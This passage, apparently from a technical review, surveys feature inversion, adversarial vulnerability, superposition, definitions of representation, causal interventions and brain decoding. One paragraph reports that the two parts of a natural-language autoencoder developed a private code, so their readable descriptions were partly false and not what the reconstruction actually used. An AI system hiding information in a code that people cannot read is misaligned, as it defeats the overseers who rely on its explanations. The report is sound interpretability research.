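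This count explains why collisions and redundancy tend to dominate in different parts of a network. The first fully connected layer of VGG16 receives 25,088 numbers and has 4,096 units, so at least 20,992 dimensions are free even if every unit is active. The first convolutional layer of VGG19 has 3.2 million units for an image of 150,528 numbers. The argument guarantees collisions there only if fewer than 5% of the units are active. (The free dimensions at a deep layer are dimensions of the previous layer's output, and images may not be able to reach all of them.)

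Li and colleagues searched for colliding images in a small digit classifier. They started from a picture of one digit and adjusted it to collide with a picture of a 7. They did this five times, each time pushing a different inactive unit as far below zero as possible, and the five resulting pictures formed the corners of a colliding region. None of the five looked like a 7, yet the network labelled all 2,000 random mixtures of them as 7s with a confidence of 1.0.

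Li and colleagues repeated the search on VGG16 with similar results. The corners were 12% to 24% as far apart as two typical ImageNet photographs, although people could hardly see the differences between the corners. To get visible differences, they then restricted the search to images assembled from patches of real photographs. Starting from a picture of a church, they found a region that collided with a picture of a cleaver. All the mixtures they sampled from this region got the cleaver's label, with an average confidence of 0.80.

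One argument is that more training data cannot remove such regions, because they come from the activation function. This holds wherever few units are active, but training can still change the regions' size and which images fall inside them. The collisions the search found are approximate, so their number depends on the tolerance.

### Information that a classifier ignores

A network can treat different images alike without losing any information about them. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with an invertible network, whose final output has as many numbers as the image and determines the image completely. The classifier uses only the first 1,000 of these numbers, one for each ImageNet class. The network's error rate was 29.5%, close to VGG19's.

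Because the network is invertible, Jacobsen and colleagues could take the 1,000 class scores of one image, combine them with the remaining outputs from another, and compute the image that produces the combination. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the class probabilities of the first. They could give almost any image any set of scores this way. A search by gradient descent gave approximately the same result for ResNet152, which is not invertible.

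This network has no spare dimensions, since its feature vectors are as long as its inputs. Every layer can be inverted exactly, so the network's failures cannot come from lost information. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute them to the usual training objective, which a classifier can meet by using only enough evidence to separate the training classes. They propose adding a second classifier that predicts the label from the unused numbers, and training the network so that this classifier fails. All the evidence about the class must then be in the scores.

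In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether people share the networks' invariances. They made "model metamers" by adjusting white noise until its features at a chosen layer matched those of a natural image, as in feature inversion without a prior. About 20 people per experiment then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, so chance accuracy was about 6%.

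People recognised metamers from early layers, but their accuracy fell with depth and was close to chance at the last layers of standard networks. Each network classified its own metamers as accurately as the original images. Results were similar for networks trained without labels, networks trained on much larger datasets, and networks that recognise spoken words. When people could not recognise a metamer, other networks often could not either. Many of these blind spots are therefore specific to one model and not required by the task.

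Metamers illustrate the case where a readout region is empty. If the input that best matches a clean feature looks like noise, recovery has failed even without a perturbation, and the representation size is zero.

### Inverting adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training is the standard defence against attacks. Each step finds a small change to a training image that misleads the current network, then trains the network to label the changed image correctly. This training affects inversion, as one would expect if readout regions were closely related to resistance to attacks.

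Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, compared ResNet50 networks with and without adversarial training. Without any image prior, they adjusted the pixels of one photograph until its features in the penultimate layer matched those of another. With the standard network, the features matched but the picture still looked like the original. With the adversarially trained network, the picture came to resemble the target, even for kinds of image that were not in the training data. Matching the target's features in this network required changing the picture by much more than the attacks used in training did.

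A likely reason is that standard networks respond strongly to some faint pixel patterns, so a search can match almost any feature vector by adding them. Adversarial training weakens the response to small pixel changes, so the features change mainly when visible content does.

In *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, Teterwak, Zhang and Krishnan (2021) trained an image generator to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's final scores alone. They report that, for an adversarially trained classifier, a quick glance might confuse the reconstruction with the original. The generator adds realistic detail of its own, so this is weaker evidence than the result of a search without a prior, but the two results agree.

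A network can become easier to invert without gaining a larger readout region. The layer that Engstrom and colleagues inverted has 2,048 entries, little more than 1% of the number in the image. A linear encoder of that width could not keep the whole image, so it would have no spare dimensions to absorb noise. Their networks became easier to invert because the clean features reflected visible content better. Onoo and colleagues did not include an adversarially trained network. Measuring representation size in VGG19 with and without adversarial training would test the proposed link to robustness far more directly than the 16 photographs do.

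Feather and colleagues' results suggest that a network's robustness is only loosely linked to how recognisable its metamers are. Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every visual network they tried, although those from late layers remained harder to recognise than natural images. Training on random changes of the same size neither made metamers more recognisable nor protected the networks from attacks. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not have significantly more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.31). Two modified versions of AlexNet were equally robust, but one had much more recognisable metamers.

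Adversarial training can also worsen the opposite fault, in which a network's prediction stays the same when a small change alters an image's true class. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reports that adversarially trained classifiers are more vulnerable to such changes than undefended ones. The training teaches a network to keep its prediction fixed for every change below a certain size, but some of those changes turn one digit or object into another. This is consistent with the improvement in metamers, because metamers can differ from the original image by any amount.

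### Superposition and adversarial inputs

Research from 2025 and 2026 connects adversarial inputs to superposition, the packing of more properties into a layer than it has dimensions. When 100 unrelated properties are present in 4,096 dimensions, their overlaps with the direction of an absent property mostly cancel, so the error in reading that property is only about 0.16. If an attacker chooses the sign of each of the 100 properties, the overlaps, which average about 0.0125 in size, all add up to an error of about 1.25. That is more than the value the absent property would have if it were present. As with noise in a wide layer, a network can handle random signs well and still fail badly when an attacker chooses them.

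Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 properties into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the properties are rarer in the data, such a network packs in more of them, which increases superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, apart from a dip in vulnerability where pairs of properties share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Some adversarially trained networks were more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the directions seems to matter as well as their number.

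Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real network is less direct, because nobody can count the properties in ResNet18. They used the error of a sparse autoencoder as a substitute, reasoning that more superposition would raise the error. The error was lower for networks with stronger adversarial training. They say they know of no explanation other than less superposition, but adversarial training might make a network represent fewer or simpler properties, which would be easier to reconstruct whether or not their directions overlap less.

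Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predict both that attacks exist and what form they take. Their basic network receives evidence for several classes, compresses it into fewer numbers, and is meant to output the class with the most evidence. A four-class version with two hidden numbers shows how an attack works. Let a, b, c and d be the evidence for classes A to D, and let the hidden numbers be a − c and b − d. The network scores A as a − c and B as b − d.

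| | a | b | c | d | Score of A | Score of B | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A |
| Attacked | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.44 | B |

Class A still has the most evidence after the attack, but the network outputs B. The attack succeeds by adding a little evidence for C, which affects the choice between A and B only because C shares a dimension with A. The same attack would fail if the network had four hidden numbers, one per class.

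In general, the best attack changes each input in proportion to how much that input's direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' directions. Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks predicted this way closely matched those found by a standard gradient method, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the hidden layer had one dimension per class, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. The theory also explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. When classes in the training data were strongly correlated, separately trained networks arranged the directions in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% for uncorrelated data.

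They then trained vision transformers to classify small photographs, with a narrow layer before the final scores. For each successful attack, they compared the effect on classes not directly involved with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlaps are not the only cause of vulnerability in these networks. Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The network with two dimensions, which had the highest correlation, was a poor classifier, with an accuracy of only 58.7%.

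In a further test, they left the layer at its full width of 384 and increased weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. The number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the features fell from 29 to 6. By the reasoning for random noise, the layer had gained redundancy, because the features occupied fewer of its 384 dimensions. But the class directions also had fewer dimensions to share, and the correlation between the attacks and the overlaps among those directions rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

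## What the redundancy implies for interpreting features

A noisy feature vector can decode to a photograph even if no photograph produces that vector. Under the definition Onoo and colleagues propose, the vector still represents the photograph, because a feature vector represents whatever a readout recovers from it, regardless of what caused the vector.

### Two definitions of representation

The opposing position is the causal view, on which a feature vector f(x) represents the input x that produced it. Onoo and colleagues associate this view with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *Psychosemantics* (1987).

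Under the readout definition, a feature vector h represents a signal s, relative to a readout π, if and only if π(h) = s. The signal can be the whole input or a property of it, such as the class of the main object. To define error, Onoo and colleagues add a reference mapping π̄, which gives the true signal for each input. The feature vector f(x) misrepresents the input x when π(f(x)) differs from π̄(x), provided that the encoder f and the readout get at least two different signals right on other inputs.

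Their main example is a person who sees a rope and reports a snake. The input x is the scene, f(x) is the activity in the person's visual cortex, and the readout is the report. The reference mapping gives "rope" and the readout gives "snake", so the activity represents a snake and misrepresents the scene. On the causal view as they describe it, the activity represents a rope because a rope caused it, so there is no error to explain. They also let the encoder depend on the state of the brain, so the same scene can produce different activity and the correct report on a second look.

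Dreams fit the definition too. When someone dreams of a dog, the activity represents a dog although none is present. Onoo and colleagues do not count this as misrepresentation in the strict sense, because there is no stimulus to misrepresent.

The objection to the causal view works only against its simplest version. In Fodor's own theory, ropes sometimes trigger the "snake" state only because snakes do, while snakes would trigger it whether or not ropes did, so the state is about snakes. Theories based on information have a similar difficulty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state can carry the information that a snake is present only if one is. If representing something meant just carrying information about it, no state could misrepresent. The readout definition avoids this problem because a readout can return a false answer, but it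 makes content depend entirely on the choice of readout.

### How the readout determines the content

Suppose VGG19 labels a photograph of a rope as "snake". Under the definition, the feature vector at an early layer misrepresents the photograph if the readout is the network's own label, but represents it correctly if the readout is feature inversion. We therefore can't say what the vector represents without specifying a readout.

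When inversion is the readout, a clean feature can hardly misrepresent its input. The true input matches its own feature vector perfectly, so the search for a matching input can return a different one only if it stops too early or if another input matches equally well. Nearly all the experiments on representation size use inversion, so they do not test the account of misrepresentation.

Onoo and colleagues chose inversion because it assumes little about how the information is stored, and they allow any other readout in its place. But if any readout is allowed, the standard for representing a property becomes very easy to meet. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues, under a mild assumption, that BERT's vectors for a sentence contain exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. Processing cannot add information about the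 sentence, and none is lost if the vectors still determine the sentence. A powerful enough readout could then recover every property of the text, including whether its number of letters is prime, though few people would conclude that BERT represents that property.

Decoding can also succeed when the experimenter is wrong about the code. In a simulation, *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* decoded the binary form of numbers from features based on their decimal digits. This works because a systematic rule connects the two forms, so successful decoding does not show which form a system uses.

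A decoder can add content that it learned in training and that the vector lacks, like the decoders that coloured grass green from greyscale features. Natural-language autoencoders have a version of this problem. One part of the system describes a hidden state in words and another rebuilds the state from the description. Researchers take a good match as evidence that the description is faithful. In July 2026, Dingeto reported that descriptions from a released system for Qwen-2.5-7B allowed reconstruction well above chance, but only about 2% of their specific claims affected the result, so the match reflected the gist rather than the details. In tests with known correct answers, the two parts developed a private code in all five runs, and the reconstruction relied on false wording in the descriptions.

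### When two feature vectors differ

Researchers often use the distance between two feature vectors to measure how much their content differs. Redundancy makes this unreliable for altered vectors. A decoder can recover a photograph after a large random change to its features but fail after a much smaller change towards another photograph's features, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

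Whether changing a feature vector alters its content can also depend on how it is decoded. The decoder that Allakhverdov and colleagues trained first divides each patch vector by its length, so doubling every entry doesn't change the decoded image. By contrast, when the toy encoder f(a, b) = (a, a, b, b) is inverted, doubling the clean feature (3, 3, 5, 5) to (6, 6, 10, 10) changes the decoded input from (3, 5) to (6, 10).

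Other changes that preserve vector length do alter the image that Allakhverdov and colleagues' decoder produces. The researchers looked for a single matrix that would turn an image's features into those of the same image with red and blue swapped. They required the matrix to preserve lengths and, like the colour swap, to undo itself when applied twice. Applying it to the patch vectors swapped the colours in the reconstruction.

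These problems mainly affect vectors that have been altered, for example by adding noise, rounding or steering. If two unaltered vectors differ, they must come from different inputs, though the difference may not affect the network's output.

### Information that is present but unused

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) offer a rival definition, in which a pattern of brain activity represents information if its function is to convey that information to later regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. By this standard, inverting a middle layer does not show that the layer represents the recovered information, because the inversion does not involve the later layers.

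The philosopher Jacqueline Harding has proposed criteria for representation in language models that also require use. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes them, a system represents a property only if it uses the information in its activations to perform a given task and could also misrepresent that property. The paper objects that tying representation to one task makes the explanation less general. It also drops the misrepresentation requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain neither success nor failure.

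The two kinds of definition coincide if the readout is the rest of the network. Vectors then count as representing the same thing if the later layers respond to them in nearly the same way. In language models, a region of such vectors is an activation plateau, and the available evidence suggests that plateaus are much smaller than the regions from which an outside search can recover the text.

Neuroscientists have debated for longer whether the brain uses the information that can be decoded from it. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises the "decoder's dictum", the principle that successful decoding is strong evidence of what a brain region represents. One of its counterexamples is a brain-scanning study in which a classifier identified visual motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex but only 65% from the region known as MT+. Yet most cells in MT+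 respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex. The higher accuracy may come from a bias in how responses in the primary visual cortex vary across the visual field.

Failure to decode information is also unreliable evidence that it is absent. Single-neuron recordings in monkeys show that certain brain regions strongly represent face identity, but classifiers could not recover it from scans of the same regions.

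Ritchie and colleagues consider behaviour a better guide, though still not a sufficient one. They describe a shape-recognition experiment in which researchers could decode the shape category from two visual areas. In the lateral occipital cortex, decoding succeeded when the person answered correctly and failed when they answered wrongly. The other area showed no such difference, so its information probably did not drive the answers.

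Many neuroscientists restrict themselves to linear classifiers, reasoning that a single later neuron could compute the same weighted sum. Yukiyasu Kamitani, one of the researchers behind the readout definition, helped establish this caution in 2005, when he and Frank Tong warned that nonlinear methods may reflect the decoding algorithm's tuning instead of the brain's. Ritchie and colleagues think that even linear classifiers find information the brain does not use. Feature inversion is far more flexible than either kind of method, since it runs the encoder thousands of times to find a match. This makes it a poor model of how later layers use the information in a layer, though it is a good test of what information that layer retains.

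### Interventions that create unnatural states

In an artificial network, researchers can directly test whether the network uses a feature by changing the feature vector and observing the output. Because the representation is redundant, however, the changed vector may be one that no input produces. In the toy network, for example, (6, 0, 9, 1) decodes to the same input as a clean feature, but it gives h₁ − h₂ a value that no real input produces. An intervention can therefore leave the decoded input unchanged but put later layers into states they never normally reach.

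Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions do push states away from the natural ones. They examined three methods:

- adding the average difference between two classes
- replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions that carry a variable and swaps the values along them between two inputs

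Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if it doesn't affect the later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention.

One example of a hidden pathway is a circuit with four inputs and three ReLU units. The circuit sums the units' outputs and returns class A if the total is positive. The third unit computes max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The average difference between the A and B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the last two rows show the result of adding it to each B state.

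| State | Input to the circuit | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

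Both shifted states give the answer A, but the first does so only through the third unit, which no natural A state activates. The intervention therefore does not confirm that the circuit distinguishes A from B by their average difference.

The damage can also go unnoticed. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class, C, and an extra value that depends on the context. After the intervention, the circuit still outputs A when the context value is low. At 0.9, it outputs C, even though that value is too low to produce C from any natural state. An experimenter who tested only low context values would miss this.

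As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with an added penalty that pulls the altered states towards natural ones with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, this brought the states closer to the natural distribution without making the intervention less accurate. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when the departures are smaller.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, give strong evidence for that caution. They added extra pathways to GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway has a threshold just above the highest value reached on any test prompt, so it stays inactive and does not change the model's answers. After an intervention, they could switch the pathways off to see whether the new answer had depended on them.

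They ran 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" and choosing "is" or "are". They then tested whether distance from natural states could be used to identify which successful interventions had used a planted pathway. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task. Scores below 0.5 mean the misleading interventions tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones. On the verb task, the same measures never exceeded 0.62.

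Liu and Chen's own test restricts each unit in the later layers to the range it covers on natural prompts with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. When only the combination of values was unusual, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version of the test helped in some of those cases, but they consider the problem open.

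Planted pathways show what can happen but not how often. In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their usual range. In the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test on the "is" or "are" task. That test barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, so its result does not apply to ordinary interventions. The check can also miss pathways that keep every unit within its usual range, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia do not rule out hidden pathways.

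### Source-grounded inversion

Ordinary inversion is also limited as a tool for interpretation because, when many inputs match one feature vector, it returns only one of them, and the starting point and image prior influence which one. Huang and colleagues instead sample many of the matching inputs, while *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (Shu, 2026) uses the computation that produced the feature.

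A pooling unit that outputs the larger of two numbers shows the difference between searching for a matching input and computing a source-grounded inverse. The inputs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −20) all give 3, so a search could return any of them. If we know that the source was (3, 1), we also know that the 3 came from the first position, so an ideal source-grounded inverse is (3, 0). For the source (1, 3) it is (0, 3), although the feature is the same.

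The answer (3, 0) is not the original input, and Shu does not intend it to be. The second number had no effect on the feature, so it does not belong in a picture of what the feature extracted. Shu therefore does not judge whether an inverse is correct by its similarity to the source image.

In a real network, the method works backwards from the chosen feature, one stage at a time:

1. Run the source input through the network, and record which units are active and how each stage responds to small changes.
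2. Use backpropagation to carry the chosen feature back one stage. This gives a signal about which earlier values affect the feature, but the signal is not an estimate of those values.
3. Convert the signal into an estimate with a linear map fitted in advance on other inputs. The map is a Wiener filter, the linear estimator with the smallest average squared error.
4. Carry the estimate forward again through the same local responses, compare it with the feature, and use a second fitted map to correct the remaining error.
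5. Repeat until the estimate reaches the input.

After the maps have been fitted, each new question takes a single backward pass instead of a search.

A method with access to the source image could leak that image into its output. In Shu's controls for this, setting a feature to zero gives an inverse of zero, different channels of the same layer give different structures, and substituting another input's local responses changes the inverse accordingly. In a vision transformer, the inverse of a single patch's feature mostly covers the matching part of the image in early layers and spreads more widely in later ones.

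Shu states that decodability does not establish that the network uses a feature, and therefore tests use separately. For each prediction, Shu selects groups of features that appear to support it and alters them inside the network. In all 48 combinations of model, layer and group size, this reduced the prediction's margin more than altering random groups did. The evidence of use comes from these interventions, since Shu never feeds the inverse images back into the network and they only illustrate the features. The interventions could create unnatural states, but the comparison with random groups makes that less likely to explain the whole effect.

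Shu also applied the method to GPT-2 Small, where the inverse is a set of input vectors, one per token. At layer 6, the inverse weighted relevant cue words more than random words by 0.190 (95% interval 0.096 to 0.297). Shu chose that layer because the effect peaked there in an exploratory analysis, so the figure probably overstates the typical effect.

The method addresses a narrower question than the readout definition. It needs a source input, so it suits clean features but has no obvious application to a vector of unknown origin. It also has no independent standard for a correct inverse, so the controls are the main reason to trust the images.

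### Brain decoding as a test case

People who interpret features most often work with vectors that no image produced when they do brain decoding. In a typical system, a translator, usually a linear regression, predicts a network's feature vector from a scan of someone looking at a picture, and a generator turns the predicted vector into an image. Onoo and colleagues suggest that large readout regions may explain why this works despite inaccurate predictions, and that networks with even larger regions might improve the results. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their framework's relevance to neuroscience.

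The suggestion assumes that prediction errors resemble random noise. *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse* (Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani, 2025) shows that the errors of a common type of translator do not. If the regression uses the same brain measurements to predict every entry, each prediction is a weighted sum of the feature vectors in the training set. With 1,200 training images, all predictions lie in a space of at most 1,200 dimensions, even when the layer has hundreds of thousands of entries.

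Such errors are worse than noise because inversion can average out added noise but cannot restore a part of the signal that the translator never predicts. In the toy encoder, suppose a = b in every training input, so every training vector has four equal entries. For the input (3, 5), the translator's best possible prediction is then (4, 4, 4, 4), which inversion decodes as (4, 4). This prediction is only 2 units from the clean feature (3, 3, 5, 5), while (6, 0, 9, 1), which decodes correctly, is about 7 units away.

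Otsuka and colleagues measured the effect on real scans. They calculated the best prediction that the restricted space allowed for each test image and compared its squared error with that of the actual prediction. The restriction alone accounted for 70% of the error for natural photographs and 40% for artificial shapes. Inverting the true features gave nearly perfect images, but inverting the best restricted predictions gave blurred ones, so large readout regions were not enough to make these predictions decode accurately. An earlier system that chooses different brain measurements for each entry can give sharper images.

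Other systems produce sharp, realistic pictures for a different reason. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) examined two systems that predict CLIP features and pass them to a diffusion model. Both had impressive reported results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which has about 30,000 scans per person. The text features of the dataset's images form only about 40 clusters, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis, and the test images fall into the same clusters as the training images.

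Both systems' reconstructions were much worse on a second dataset, which was designed to keep the test categories out of the training set. The pictures still looked realistic, even when the person had been looking at a simple geometric shape. Shirakawa and colleagues also shuffled the brain data so that it contained no information about the individual images. They still obtained convincing results when they generated five pictures and kept the one most similar to the target, a selection procedure that one of the original studies had used.

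They then gave the generators the true features of each image instead of features decoded from brain activity. The two diffusion systems produced pictures with similar subjects but a different appearance. Tolerance to noise therefore cannot explain their success, since they fail to recover the image even from clean features. An older system that inverts VGG19 features passed this check and gave faithful reconstructions on both datasets.

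The older system's success fits the suggestion about readout regions, but that system also has a weaker image prior and a different translator, so the comparison does not show which difference explains its success. Kamitani co-authored the older system, the criticism and the readout definition, so an independent replication would be especially useful.

*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) explains why a realistic picture is weak evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. The strength of the evidence from a test depends on how much more often genuine reconstructions pass it than spurious ones do. If, for illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, then realism multiplies the odds that a reconstruction is genuine by only about 1.06. If the test is instead to pick the true image out of 100 candidates, and 90% of genuine reconstructions pass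 but only 1% of spurious ones do, then passing multiplies the odds by 90.

An identification test can also mislead. If a system reconstructs images from CLIP features and the test compares images using CLIP features, the test partly checks the system against itself. Kamitani and Shirakawa describe reconstructions that scored about 75% on such a test, where chance is 50%, although they looked substantially different from the targets and did little better than chance on a pixel comparison.

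*Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, describes a control that runs the whole system without a brain signal. If convincing pictures still appear, they come from the generator. The highest noise level in the VGG19 experiment, 0.99, is roughly equivalent to this control, and recovery at that level typically fails even from the first layer. To test the explanation for brain decoding, researchers could add real prediction errors to clean VGG19 features and compare the results with those for random noise of the same length.
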